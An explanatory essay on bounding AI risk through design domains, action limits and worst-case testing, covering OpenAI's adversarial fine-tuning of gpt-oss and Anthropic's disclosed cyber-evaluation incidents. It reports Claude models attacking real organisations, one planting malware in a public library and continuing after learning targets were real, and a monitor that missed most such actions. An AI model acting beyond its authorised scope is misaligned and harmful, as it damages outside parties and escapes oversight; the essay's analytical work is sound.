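Testers of general-purpose AI may not agree on what counts as a failure. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, observes that developers of narrow AI can measure accuracy on a task fixed in advance, whereas open-ended outputs have no settled standard of correctness. A pedestrian detector can be checked against whether someone was in the road, but two officers may disagree about whether a summary of a case file left out something important.

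The objection is strong against a list of inputs, but nobody can list every driving situation either, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. The sample ODD for a city taxi had only eight lines, and a painting of a bus could still confuse a car that satisfied them all. A company can write a similarly short list for an agent if it lists what the agent may access and do instead of what people may type, and the objection is much weaker against such a list. *AI-GRACE* (2026) uses such a list, called an "Agent Operating Envelope", which specifies the accounts, data, tools and counterparties, the permitted actions, and how long the mandate lasts.

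### Estimating the worst case

Neither kind of list helps once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change. OpenAI faced this problem with gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that tests of the released version miss the main danger, because determined attackers can retrain it. They wanted to know how dangerous such attackers could make the model.

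The researchers, all at OpenAI, defined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained private copies of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the copies with other models.

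On average, the altered copies performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The researchers thought gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

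This is worst-case analysis over a stated set, namely everything an attacker with those resources could do. As with the storm catalogues used to design American dams, the worst case that people find may be milder than the worst case that exists. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case, partly because their training data were limited and their tools simple. Copies of a published model also stay in circulation, so later attackers can use methods on them that nobody had in 2025.

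The result also depends on the attacker. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and noted that OpenAI's scope left out better-funded groups, such as a biology company that might retrain the model heavily and publish the new version for others to build on.

OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had met five of the six urgent recommendations and partly met the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't check a model against those thresholds the way an inspector can check a dam's spillway against a published design flood.

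Comparing a release with existing models also lets the risk rise gradually. If each new open-weight model is allowed to score two points above the best one available, ten releases can raise the level by 20 points in small steps. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers by having them retrieve hidden information from another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations during such tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built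 the exercises.

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 put malware in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A third, unreleased model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

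The tests relied heavily on the machines being offline. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do, which it describes as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The machines turned out not to be contained, so by that standard it wasn't safe to run the tests without safeguards. The instructions also didn't say which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the model could reach it.

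The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That average mainly reflects how seldom the dangerous conditions arose. When Anthropic recreated similar conditions in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably too high, because the testing program tried to provoke bad behaviour, and because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, the gap between 82% and one in 23,500 is a good reason to distrust an overall rate.

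In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It changed its mind after replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So an accurate briefing might have been enough for Opus 4.7 but not for Mythos 5.

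One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the worst case. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which described the surroundings as simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning. The monitor had inherited the model's error, just as the monitor tied to the runway detector inherited the detector's error in heavy noise.

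### Limiting the use, the effects or the model

Testers can't test a model on everything, but defining a domain for each deployment gives them a finite job, such as checking whether the model explains appointment letters correctly and declines to diagnose moles. The main weakness of this approach is that a domain describes conditions without enforcing them. In Anthropic's exercises, internet access was available even though the written conditions clearly said there was none.

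Limits on what an AI system can do protect people even when nobody has predicted the input. Suppose ordinary software restricts an agent to paying approved suppliers, at most 500 dollars at a time and 20 times a day. The agent can then lose at most 10,000 dollars a day, whatever anyone writes to it. But a hundred such agents could lose a million dollars a day if one forged email fooled them all, which is why *AI-GRACE* requires companies to assess total exposure and simultaneous actions.

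But the limits have to work, and the isolation that failed in Anthropic's tests was a limit of this kind. Many jobs also need wide access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. A spending cap also cannot stop a chatbot from giving a patient dangerous advice.

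A worst-case standard for the model itself would cover those gaps, because a model that met it would behave well wherever it was used. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, but also that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". It is hard to show that a model meets such a standard. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, and the company calls the space of conditions in which a model might misbehave "vast". By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure in one condition can show a failure rate below one in 1,000 there, but they provide no such bound for untested conditions.

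For an agent that runs on its operator's computers, limits on what it can affect deserve the most weight, because an inspector can check them without predicting what people will type. The design domain helps the operator decide which limits to set. The operator should test the limits before each run, for example by having the machine try to reach the internet and cancelling the run if it succeeds. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can ignore the stated domain and remove the limits, so its developer has to rely on a worst-case estimate before release, though that estimate may be too low.
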